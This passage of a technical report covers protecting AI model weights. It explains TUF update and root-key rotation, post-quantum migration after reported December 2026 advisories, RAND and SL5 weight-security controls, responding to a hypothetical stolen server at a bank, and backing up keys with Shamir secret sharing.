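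In this example, the developer withdraws version 1 by publishing targets file 12, which lists only version 2 of the model. A server that has accepted file 12 refuses file 11, even though the signature on file 11 is valid. The developer has to remove version 1 from the list because TUF prevents servers from returning to an old list, but not from using an old model that is still on the current one.

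An attacker who controls the network could hide file 12 from a server by sending it only older files. This works for at most a day, because the timestamp file then expires and TUF stops the update. As with WCM's renewals, the limit depends on a correct clock, and a shorter limit makes an outage more disruptive. When an update is stopped, the operator has to decide whether the server may keep running the model it has already loaded.

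Separating the roles limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The timestamp key is used to sign every day, so it is normally kept on a machine connected to the internet, while the root and targets keys can stay offline. Someone who steals the timestamp key can delay news of an update but can't approve an altered model.

A server also has to retain the highest version numbers it has seen, which a virtual machine that starts afresh each time can't do. It's better to keep them in a monotonic counter at the key broker, as with WCM's manifests. If each model has its own data key, the broker can also withhold the key for version 1.

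### Replacing the root keys

The root keys deserve the most protection because they can replace all the others. Suppose the developer gives one root key to each of five people and requires any three to sign. The table shows three changes to the root file, the last of which replaces all five keys.

| Root version | Keys it lists | Signatures a device requires before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | already accepted |
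| 6 | A, B, C, D, F | three of version 5's keys and three of version 6's |
| 7 | A, B, C, F, G | three of version 6's keys and three of version 7's |
| 8 | H, I, J, K, L | three of version 7's keys and three of version 8's |

For versions 6 and 7, the holders of A, B and C can meet both requirements with one signature each. Version 8 shares no keys with version 7, so it needs six signatures. The three from the old keys show that the people already in charge approved the change, and the three from the new keys show that those keys work.

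A device last updated at version 5 has only keys A to E. If A, F and G provided the old-key signatures on version 8, the device could verify only A's. It has to download version 6, which introduces F, then version 7, which introduces G, then version 8. TUF requires each version number to be exactly one higher than the last, so the device can't skip ahead even if A, B and C signed version 8. The device accepts versions 6 and 7 even if they have expired, but version 8 must be in date. The developer has to keep every root file available for devices that return after a long absence.

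If a thief steals two keys or a fire destroys them, the other three holders can sign a root version that removes those keys. If a fire destroys three, the remaining two holders can't approve a new one, and devices will stop accepting updates once the current root file expires.

If a thief copies three of version 7's keys, the rules no longer protect devices that hold version 7. The thief can write a false version 8 that lists five of the thief's own keys, then sign it with the three stolen keys and three of those five. A device that accepts it will load whatever models the thief approves and will reject the developer's later root files.

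The developer can still publish the genuine version 8, and the thief can't deceive devices that have already accepted it. Any other device will accept whichever version 8 reaches it first. The developer therefore needs another way to get the genuine root file to these devices, such as a new serving image with the file built in. The key broker could then withhold the data key from servers running any other image.

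Old root keys remain dangerous after the developer replaces them. Someone who steals A, B and C a year later can still deceive a device left at version 5, 6 or 7. The holders should therefore destroy their old private keys once they have signed version 8 and tested it. Devices can still check the old signatures, because that requires only the public keys.

### Replacing the algorithm as well as the key

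A threshold of three protects against theft only if a thief has to steal each key separately. If mathematicians find a fast way to calculate private keys from public ones, an attacker can take all five public keys from the root file and calculate their private keys. New keys for the same algorithm would be just as weak.

The developer can reduce this risk by mixing algorithms, since TUF lets each root key use a different one. For example, two keys could use elliptic curves, two could use RSA, and one could use a post-quantum algorithm, which should also withstand quantum computers. A flaw in any one method would then expose at most two keys, but a large quantum computer could break both elliptic curves and RSA, exposing four.

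TUF can also introduce a new algorithm through an ordinary root change, but every device first needs software that can check the new signatures. Devices must also stop trusting the old key. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that attackers who can forge certificates under an old root can deceive every client that still trusts it, including clients that already trust its replacement. Secure Boot has the same problem until owners put the 2011 certificate on the deny-list. Signing a model with both algorithms eases the change, but it improves security only if servers require both signatures.

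If the timestamp service also uses the weak algorithm, an attacker can calculate its key and forge a timestamp dated before the weakness became known. Before attacks become practical, the developer should therefore sign its models again with the new algorithm and get new timestamps from a service that also uses it.

For Sigstore, this means first replacing the algorithms used by the certification authority, the log and the timestamp service. If an attacker needs a week to calculate a release system's private key, its ten-minute certificate will already have expired, and the attacker can use it only by also forging the timestamp.

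### The warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged owners and suppliers of military and intelligence systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms.

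Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing the software won't remove them. The companies said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and did not publish their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

This discovery is easy to confuse with theoretical results on lattices that Anthropic had also published that week. Lattices are the mathematical basis of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic say the two findings are unrelated. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, independent cryptographers judged that the lattice attack fell far short of compromising the current standards.

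The best public clue to the affected algorithms is a technical advisory from the NSA. In it, the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic-curve signatures that don't use the larger curves P-384 and P-521, which includes the widely used 256-bit methods P-256 and Ed25519. For new root keys that can't yet be post-quantum, the NSA accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and it allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older equipment.

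*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA was recommending P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA before the discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened the algorithms on its list.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds it odd that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA but not P-256, which NIST rates as stronger. Some old equipment may support only 2,048-bit RSA, which would explain the exception. But Google's Chrome will also stop trusting intermediate certification authorities' P-256 keys while continuing to trust their 2,048-bit RSA keys. The NSA's older recommendations don't explain that decision, so Valsorda's conclusion seems more likely than not, though it remains an inference.

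RSA may not be safe for long either. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he told people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

### What to change for models, firmware and hardware

Model signatures are among the easier ones to replace. The OMS software accepts both P-256 and P-384 keys, so a developer that uses P-256 can change to P-384 as a stopgap while it prepares for ML-DSA. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, but the increase is negligible for a terabyte of weights.

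Firmware is harder because the manufacturer may have built the algorithm that checks it permanently into the chip. The NSA warns that such algorithms may be difficult or impossible to update, and that some owners will have to replace the hardware. Hurst recommends asking suppliers, before buying, how to change this algorithm. The developer could refuse to register the bank's next 64 servers unless the supplier gives a satisfactory answer.

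For software and firmware signatures, Stern (2026) lists two algorithms, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on hash functions, so a weakness in elliptic curves or lattices wouldn't affect them. But each LMS or XMSS private key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and signing two different messages with the same one-time key may let an attacker forge signatures. A signing machine restored from an old backup could reuse a one-time key, so a manufacturer that adopts these algorithms has to protect its signing equipment against rollback.

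Attestation is also at risk. Intel's attestation keys for SGX and TDX use P-256, while AMD's VCEK and the attestation keys in NVIDIA's GPUs use P-384. If attackers could break P-256, they could calculate a server's private key from its public certificate and forge reports without opening the machine. Raising the minimum firmware version would not help, because they could repeat the calculation for the new key.

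Some servers keep an identity key in a small security chip called a TPM. Garrett says most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He estimates that extracting a key from one costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on a disk. But Garrett doesn't know what breaking P-256 costs, and the companies haven't published a figure.

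The exchange in which the broker sends a server the data key is vulnerable if it relies on elliptic curves. Someone who recorded it and copied the encrypted weight files could decrypt the weights once a quantum attack on elliptic curves became practical. The developer can't protect an exchange after someone has recorded it, although it can sign its models again later. The file encryption is less of a concern, because it uses AES-256, which the NSA still recommends. Valsorda advises protecting key exchanges first, with a post-quantum method called ML-KEM.

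## Responding to a lost server under the RAND and SL5 standards

A developer has to respond to a lost server within minutes, whereas it can plan a change of algorithm over months. Two published standards for protecting model weights could guide that response. Both build on five security levels that RAND (2024) proposed. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one category of attacker, from amateurs with small budgets at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

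RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to attack weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed. They gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable states more than 80%. RAND advised developers to begin by moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems. It offered its security levels as guidelines, not as a compliance test.

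### From levels to controls

In August 2026 RAND published specific controls for level 3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack, and RAND expects a developer to need six to 12 months to put them in place. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's general catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. RAND's summary doesn't mention key management. NIST's catalogue covers it in control SC-12, under which an organization must set its own requirements for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying keys. A developer that adopts SC-12 as written therefore still has to decide when to replace a key and what to do when a device disappears.

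The level 5 standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe 43 controls, also based on NIST's catalogue. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs.

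Under the draft, systems that use the weights directly sit in a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated part of a network that has no outside connections. Control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and the developer chooses the limit. At one megabit per second, for example, a 1 TB model would take about 93 days to leave.

The same limit applies to the developer's own transfers, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Control SC-7(21) therefore requires the developer to move anything over the limit on encrypted disks or other physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards" that it doesn't specify. A developer with enclaves at two sites has to accept the risk of losing disks in transit.

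Commercial AI chips also lack some of the protections the draft requires, and their manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, proposes a level 5 data centre for running trained models that developers could build now with proven technologies.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stand

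On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Other outlets' accounts don't name the assessors or list the controls the companies failed to meet.

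Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers with advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission makes the reported rating more believable for Anthropic but is weaker evidence about OpenAI.

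Protothema, a Greek news outlet, reports that Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and needed cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Neither reply, as reported there, disputes the rating. *חשש בארה"ב*, an article from the Israeli outlet ynet, reports instead that OpenAI didn't immediately respond, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The article notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

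### What the standards require for keys

A separate AI security guide from RAND lists controls for model weights that are not the same as the SL3 controls. The table compares the guide's controls with the SL5 draft.

| Subject | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND's AI security guide |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | SC-28(3), for identity keys that the manufacturer builds into AI chips | No control |
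| Key storage | SC-28(3): a secure element in each AI chip that the host can't read | MW.CPMW-3: hardware-based encryption for stored weights |
| Use of keys | AC-3(2): two people approve sensitive operations on weights or their keys | MW.ACA-1: only authorized staff have access to weights |
| Rotation | No control | No control |
| Revocation | No control | No control |
| Inventory | SR-13: a list of suppliers | MW.ISM-2: a list of models in production |
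| Transport | SC-7(21): encrypted physical media between enclaves; SC-8(1) and SC-29: two encryption devices from different suppliers on other links between sites | MW.CPMW-1: encryption in transit |
| Backup | No control | MW.BR-1: regular backups of the weights |
| Lost equipment | No control | No control |

A developer still has to address the subjects missing from the SL5 column. Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well, and a developer can write a rotation schedule much faster than it can obtain a new chip. The paper's rules for signing software refer to SC-12 but don't specify what it should require. Neither list, however, includes instructions for responding to a missing server.

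The inventories are the more serious gap. The right response to a lost server depends on which machine received which key, and a list of suppliers or models doesn't show that.

### A server disappears between two sites

In a hypothetical incident, the bank sends server 31, one of its 64, to a second site by van, but the van arrives without it. The server's disk holds the 1 TB of encrypted weights and a wrapped copy of the data key. The broker is elsewhere and still works.

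Some steps are the same whatever state the server was in:

1. The custodian blocks server 31 at the key broker, for renewals as well as new releases. It blocks the processor and each GPU separately, because the thief could install the GPUs in another machine.
2. The bank revokes the certificates and passwords that would let the server connect to its network.
3. The custodian saves the broker's logs and checks whether anyone has used server 31's identity since the staff last saw it.
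4. The bank looks up which files and keys were on the server.

The first two steps take minutes and are easy to reverse if the server was only misplaced, so nobody should wait for proof of theft before taking them. Control AC-3(2) lets each organization decide which actions need two people. It would be sensible to let one person block a server but require two to unblock it.

If the bank can't tell which server is missing, the custodian may have to stop releasing the key to any of the 64 servers, and any healthy server that restarts will stay down. The inventory should therefore record each machine's identifiers, its location, the files it stores and the keys it has received. It should also show whether the machine may have sealed a key to its own disk, because otherwise the bank has to assume that it did.

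### Switched off, with the keys held elsewhere

In the mildest case, the server was off and had no sealed key. The unwrapped data key was only in memory, so it was lost when the power went off. The thief has the encrypted files, the wrapped data key and a set of genuine chips. An attack such as TEE.fail might let the thief extract the processor's attestation key and pose as server 31, but the broker now rejects that identity.

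The weights are safe for now, but the thief can decrypt the stolen copy if the data key leaks from any of the other 63 servers or if the wrapping key leaks.

The bank can prevent both by replacing the two keys and destroying the old ones while the thief has neither. It creates a new wrapping key and re-encrypts its own copies of the weights with a new data key. It then moves the 63 servers to the new data key and checks that they can restart from the new files. If the old wrapping key also protects other models' data keys, the bank has to re-wrap those too. It destroys the old data key, the old wrapping key and every backup of either only after these steps, because destroying them earlier could leave it unable to read its own files.

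After this, even though the bank never gets the stolen disk back, nobody can decrypt it unless they recorded an earlier release of the old data key and can later break that key's encryption.

### Switched off, with a sealed key on board

If the data key is sealed to the stolen server, the thief has the only machine that can unseal it. When the thief switches the server on, the approved software starts, unseals the key and can decrypt the weights without contacting the broker, so no revocation can prevent this. A monotonic counter doesn't help either, because the sealed file on the stolen disk is the latest version.

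The key and the weights are still inside a TEE, so the thief needs another attack to read them. One such attack, TEE.fail, is cheap enough for the criminals that level 3 is supposed to stop. The bank should therefore assume that the thief has the data key and the weights, or soon will.

The custodian blocks the same identities and replaces the same keys, along with any other secret the server had sealed. But a new data key no longer protects this model, only other files encrypted under the old key, such as the bank's fine-tuned version.

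The damage is smaller if the developer split the model across servers with separate data keys. If server 31 had the files and keys for only half of the model, the keys to the other half would still be secret.

The bank could avoid this case by never sealing a key on a server that might travel. If a server already holds a sealed key, the bank can switch its other machines to a new data key before the move, then remove the server's disks and erase or destroy them. If the weights have to travel too, they can go separately on an encrypted disk, as SC-7(21) requires. A thief who stole that disk would have the encrypted files but no processor that can unseal a key.

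### Taken while running

In the third case, the bank's staff moved the server on battery power to avoid a restart, and the thief kept it running, so the data key and a terabyte of decrypted weights are still in its protected memory. The block comes first because a server with a mobile connection can keep renewing its permission until the custodian blocks it.

With ten-minute renewals, an intact runtime stops and wipes its key within 10 minutes 30 seconds of the block. If the van had no connection, the runtime should have stopped within the same time after its last renewal, perhaps before the theft. The broker's logs show when that renewal was, but not whether the runtime then wiped the key. A thief with an administrator's password could have paused the virtual machine before it did.

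To fit an interposer, a thief normally has to switch the server off, which clears the key. But someone who planned to steal a running server could have fitted one beforehand, or could use a software attack such as Fabricked if the server has old firmware. The bank should assume that the thief has the weights unless it can show that the runtime stopped before the theft and that no administrator was involved. It should also assume that the thief has any user prompts and model responses that were in memory, so it may have to notify those users.

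| State of the server | What the bank should assume the thief can get | What to revoke or replace, in order | Does a new data key protect this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, keys elsewhere | Encrypted files, the wrapped data key, the chips' identity keys | Device identities, network credentials, wrapping key, data key | Yes, once the bank has destroyed the old keys |
| Off, sealed key on board | All of these, the data key and the weights | The same, then any other sealed secrets | No |
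| Running | All of these, users' data and open network sessions | The same, but the bank closes the sessions as soon as the broker has blocked the device | No |

### What evidence permits a return to service

The other 63 servers can keep serving during the response, unless the bank suspects that one of its own administrators helped the thief. Before the bank closes the incident, the custodian's logs should show that all 63 have received the new data key. The custodian should also have records that the old keys were destroyed.

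The bank also needs to know that the block works. Nobody can send the broker a genuine request from server 31, so the custodian can block a spare server in the same way and confirm that the broker refuses its request. The bank should also count its other machines, in case server 31 is not the only one missing.

Suppose the police find server 31 a week later. It passes attestation, but this is weak evidence that the server is safe, because a thief could have copied its keys or left an interposer inside. The closest control in the SL5 draft is SR-10, which covers inspecting hardware for tampering. NIST applies it to equipment that has left the organization's premises, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An inspection may find an interposer, but it can't rule out that someone copied a key and then removed the equipment used to do it.

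Because the bank can't change the chips' identity keys, the safest choice is to install a new processor and new GPUs, register their identities and keep the old identities blocked permanently. These chips probably account for most of the server's price, so the bank may prefer to buy a new server. If camera footage and unbroken seals show that server 31 spent the week in the bank's locked storeroom, the bank could unblock the old identities after an inspection.

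The bank also has to set a minimum firmware version for any machine it takes back. Control SI-7(10) requires AI chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but it doesn't exclude old signed versions, so a thief could have rolled the firmware back to a version with a known flaw.

### When the only key module fails

The bank can also lose access to its weights without any theft. If a site's wrapping key exists only inside one hardware module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them, and that module fails, the broker can no longer unwrap the data key. Servers that already hold the data key can keep running the model, but any server that restarts can't load it, even though the encrypted files are intact.

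If the developer has another copy of the data key, it can wrap that copy for a new module. If it has only the weights, it can encrypt them again with a new data key. The loss is permanent only when the bank's encrypted copy is the only one, as it might be for a model the bank fine-tuned on its own records. The running servers still have the data key in memory, but the approved software won't release it unless the builder included a function to do so.

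RAND's control MW.BR-1 requires backups of the weights, but no control in the same list covers backing up keys, so MW.BR-1 doesn't solve the problem.

Protection against theft can cause the same loss. Control SR-9 allows AI chips to erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If a key module did this after someone dropped it, the bank would lose the wrapping key, as it would in a hardware failure.

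The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the wrapping key in a second module. But Barker and Barker's warning about copies applies, because a thief could then get the key by breaking into either module.

### Backup by secret sharing

Secret sharing lets a developer back up a key in several places without storing the whole key in any of them. The developer splits the key into *shares* and chooses how many are needed to recover it. Secret sharing is one way to meet control AC-3(2), which calls for technical enforcement of dual authorization and lists split knowledge of keys among the options.

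The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. In a small example, the secret is 7 and any two of three shares should recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 16, in this case 5, as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

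*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

The three shares are the values of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

*f*(1) = 12

*f*(2) = 17, which leaves 0

*f*(3) = 22, which leaves 5

To recover the secret, two holders work out where their line crosses *x* = 0. If share number *a* has the value *y*<sub>a</sub> and share number *b* has the value *y*<sub>b</sub>, the secret is

*s* = (*b* × *y*<sub>a</sub> − *a* × *y*<sub>b</sub>) / (*b* − *a*) (mod 17)

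| Shares | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2 × 12 − 1 × 0) / 1 = 24, which leaves 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | (3 × 12 − 1 × 5) / 2 = 31 / 2; 31 leaves 14, and 14 / 2 = 7 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | (3 × 0 − 2 × 5) / 1 = −10, and −10 + 17 = 7 | 7 |

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of share 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 5, 3 with a slope of 9, or any of the other 15 values, each with its own slope. The developer chose the slope at random, so all 17 values are equally likely. Cutting a 32-byte key in half would be much worse, because each holder would know half of it. A real scheme replaces 17 with a number large enough for a 32-byte key, so that nobody can guess the secret, and each share is about as long as the key.

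Combining the shares doesn't show whether one of them is wrong. If the third holder had written down 6 instead of 5, shares 1 and 3 would give 15, which looks as plausible as 7. The developer can catch such an error by trying to unwrap a test key with the recovered key, because the integrity check will fail if the recovered key is wrong. The developer should run this test soon after making the shares, while the original module still works. The holders should enter their shares directly into a new hardware module, since anyone who combined them on an ordinary computer would have the whole wrapping key.

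When a holder leaves the company, the developer can make new shares of the same secret with another random slope. A slope of 11 gives the shares 1, 12 and 6. An old share doesn't work with a new one. For example, combining the first old share with the second new share gives 12 instead of 7. But two old shares still recover the secret, so the holders must destroy their old shares. If two old shares have leaked, the developer needs a new wrapping key.

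Who holds the shares matters, because if the bank held two of the three, it could recover the wrapping key and decrypt the weights without the broker. The developer, the custodian and an outside firm could instead hold one share each. The SL5 draft also requires at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights to have the highest of its five clearance levels. For every pair of holders to meet this requirement, at least two of the three need that clearance.

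### How many backups to keep

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of losing a copy or share over the life of the key and a 1% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Backup | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 1% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Three full copies | 0.013% | 2.97% |
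| Three shares, any two recover the key | 0.73% | 0.030% |
| Four shares, any two recover the key | 0.048% | 0.059% |
| Five shares, any three recover the key | 0.12% | 0.001% |

Keeping three full copies of the key instead of one almost eliminates the risk of losing it but nearly triples the risk of theft. The 2-of-3 scheme makes both risks lower than they are with a single copy. Adding a fourth share makes loss about 15 times less likely but doubles the chance of theft.

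These figures are too optimistic if the holders aren't independent. One fire could destroy three shares kept in the same office safe, and one burglar could steal all three. Holders who work for the same employer can also receive the same order to hand over their shares.

After a theft like that of server 31, the bank has to destroy the old wrapping key for good, and the number of backups also affects how much it has to destroy. If the backups are three full copies, the bank has to find and destroy all of them. With a 2-of-3 scheme, destroying any two shares is enough, because the remaining one reveals nothing about the key. With a 2-of-4 scheme, the bank has to destroy three.
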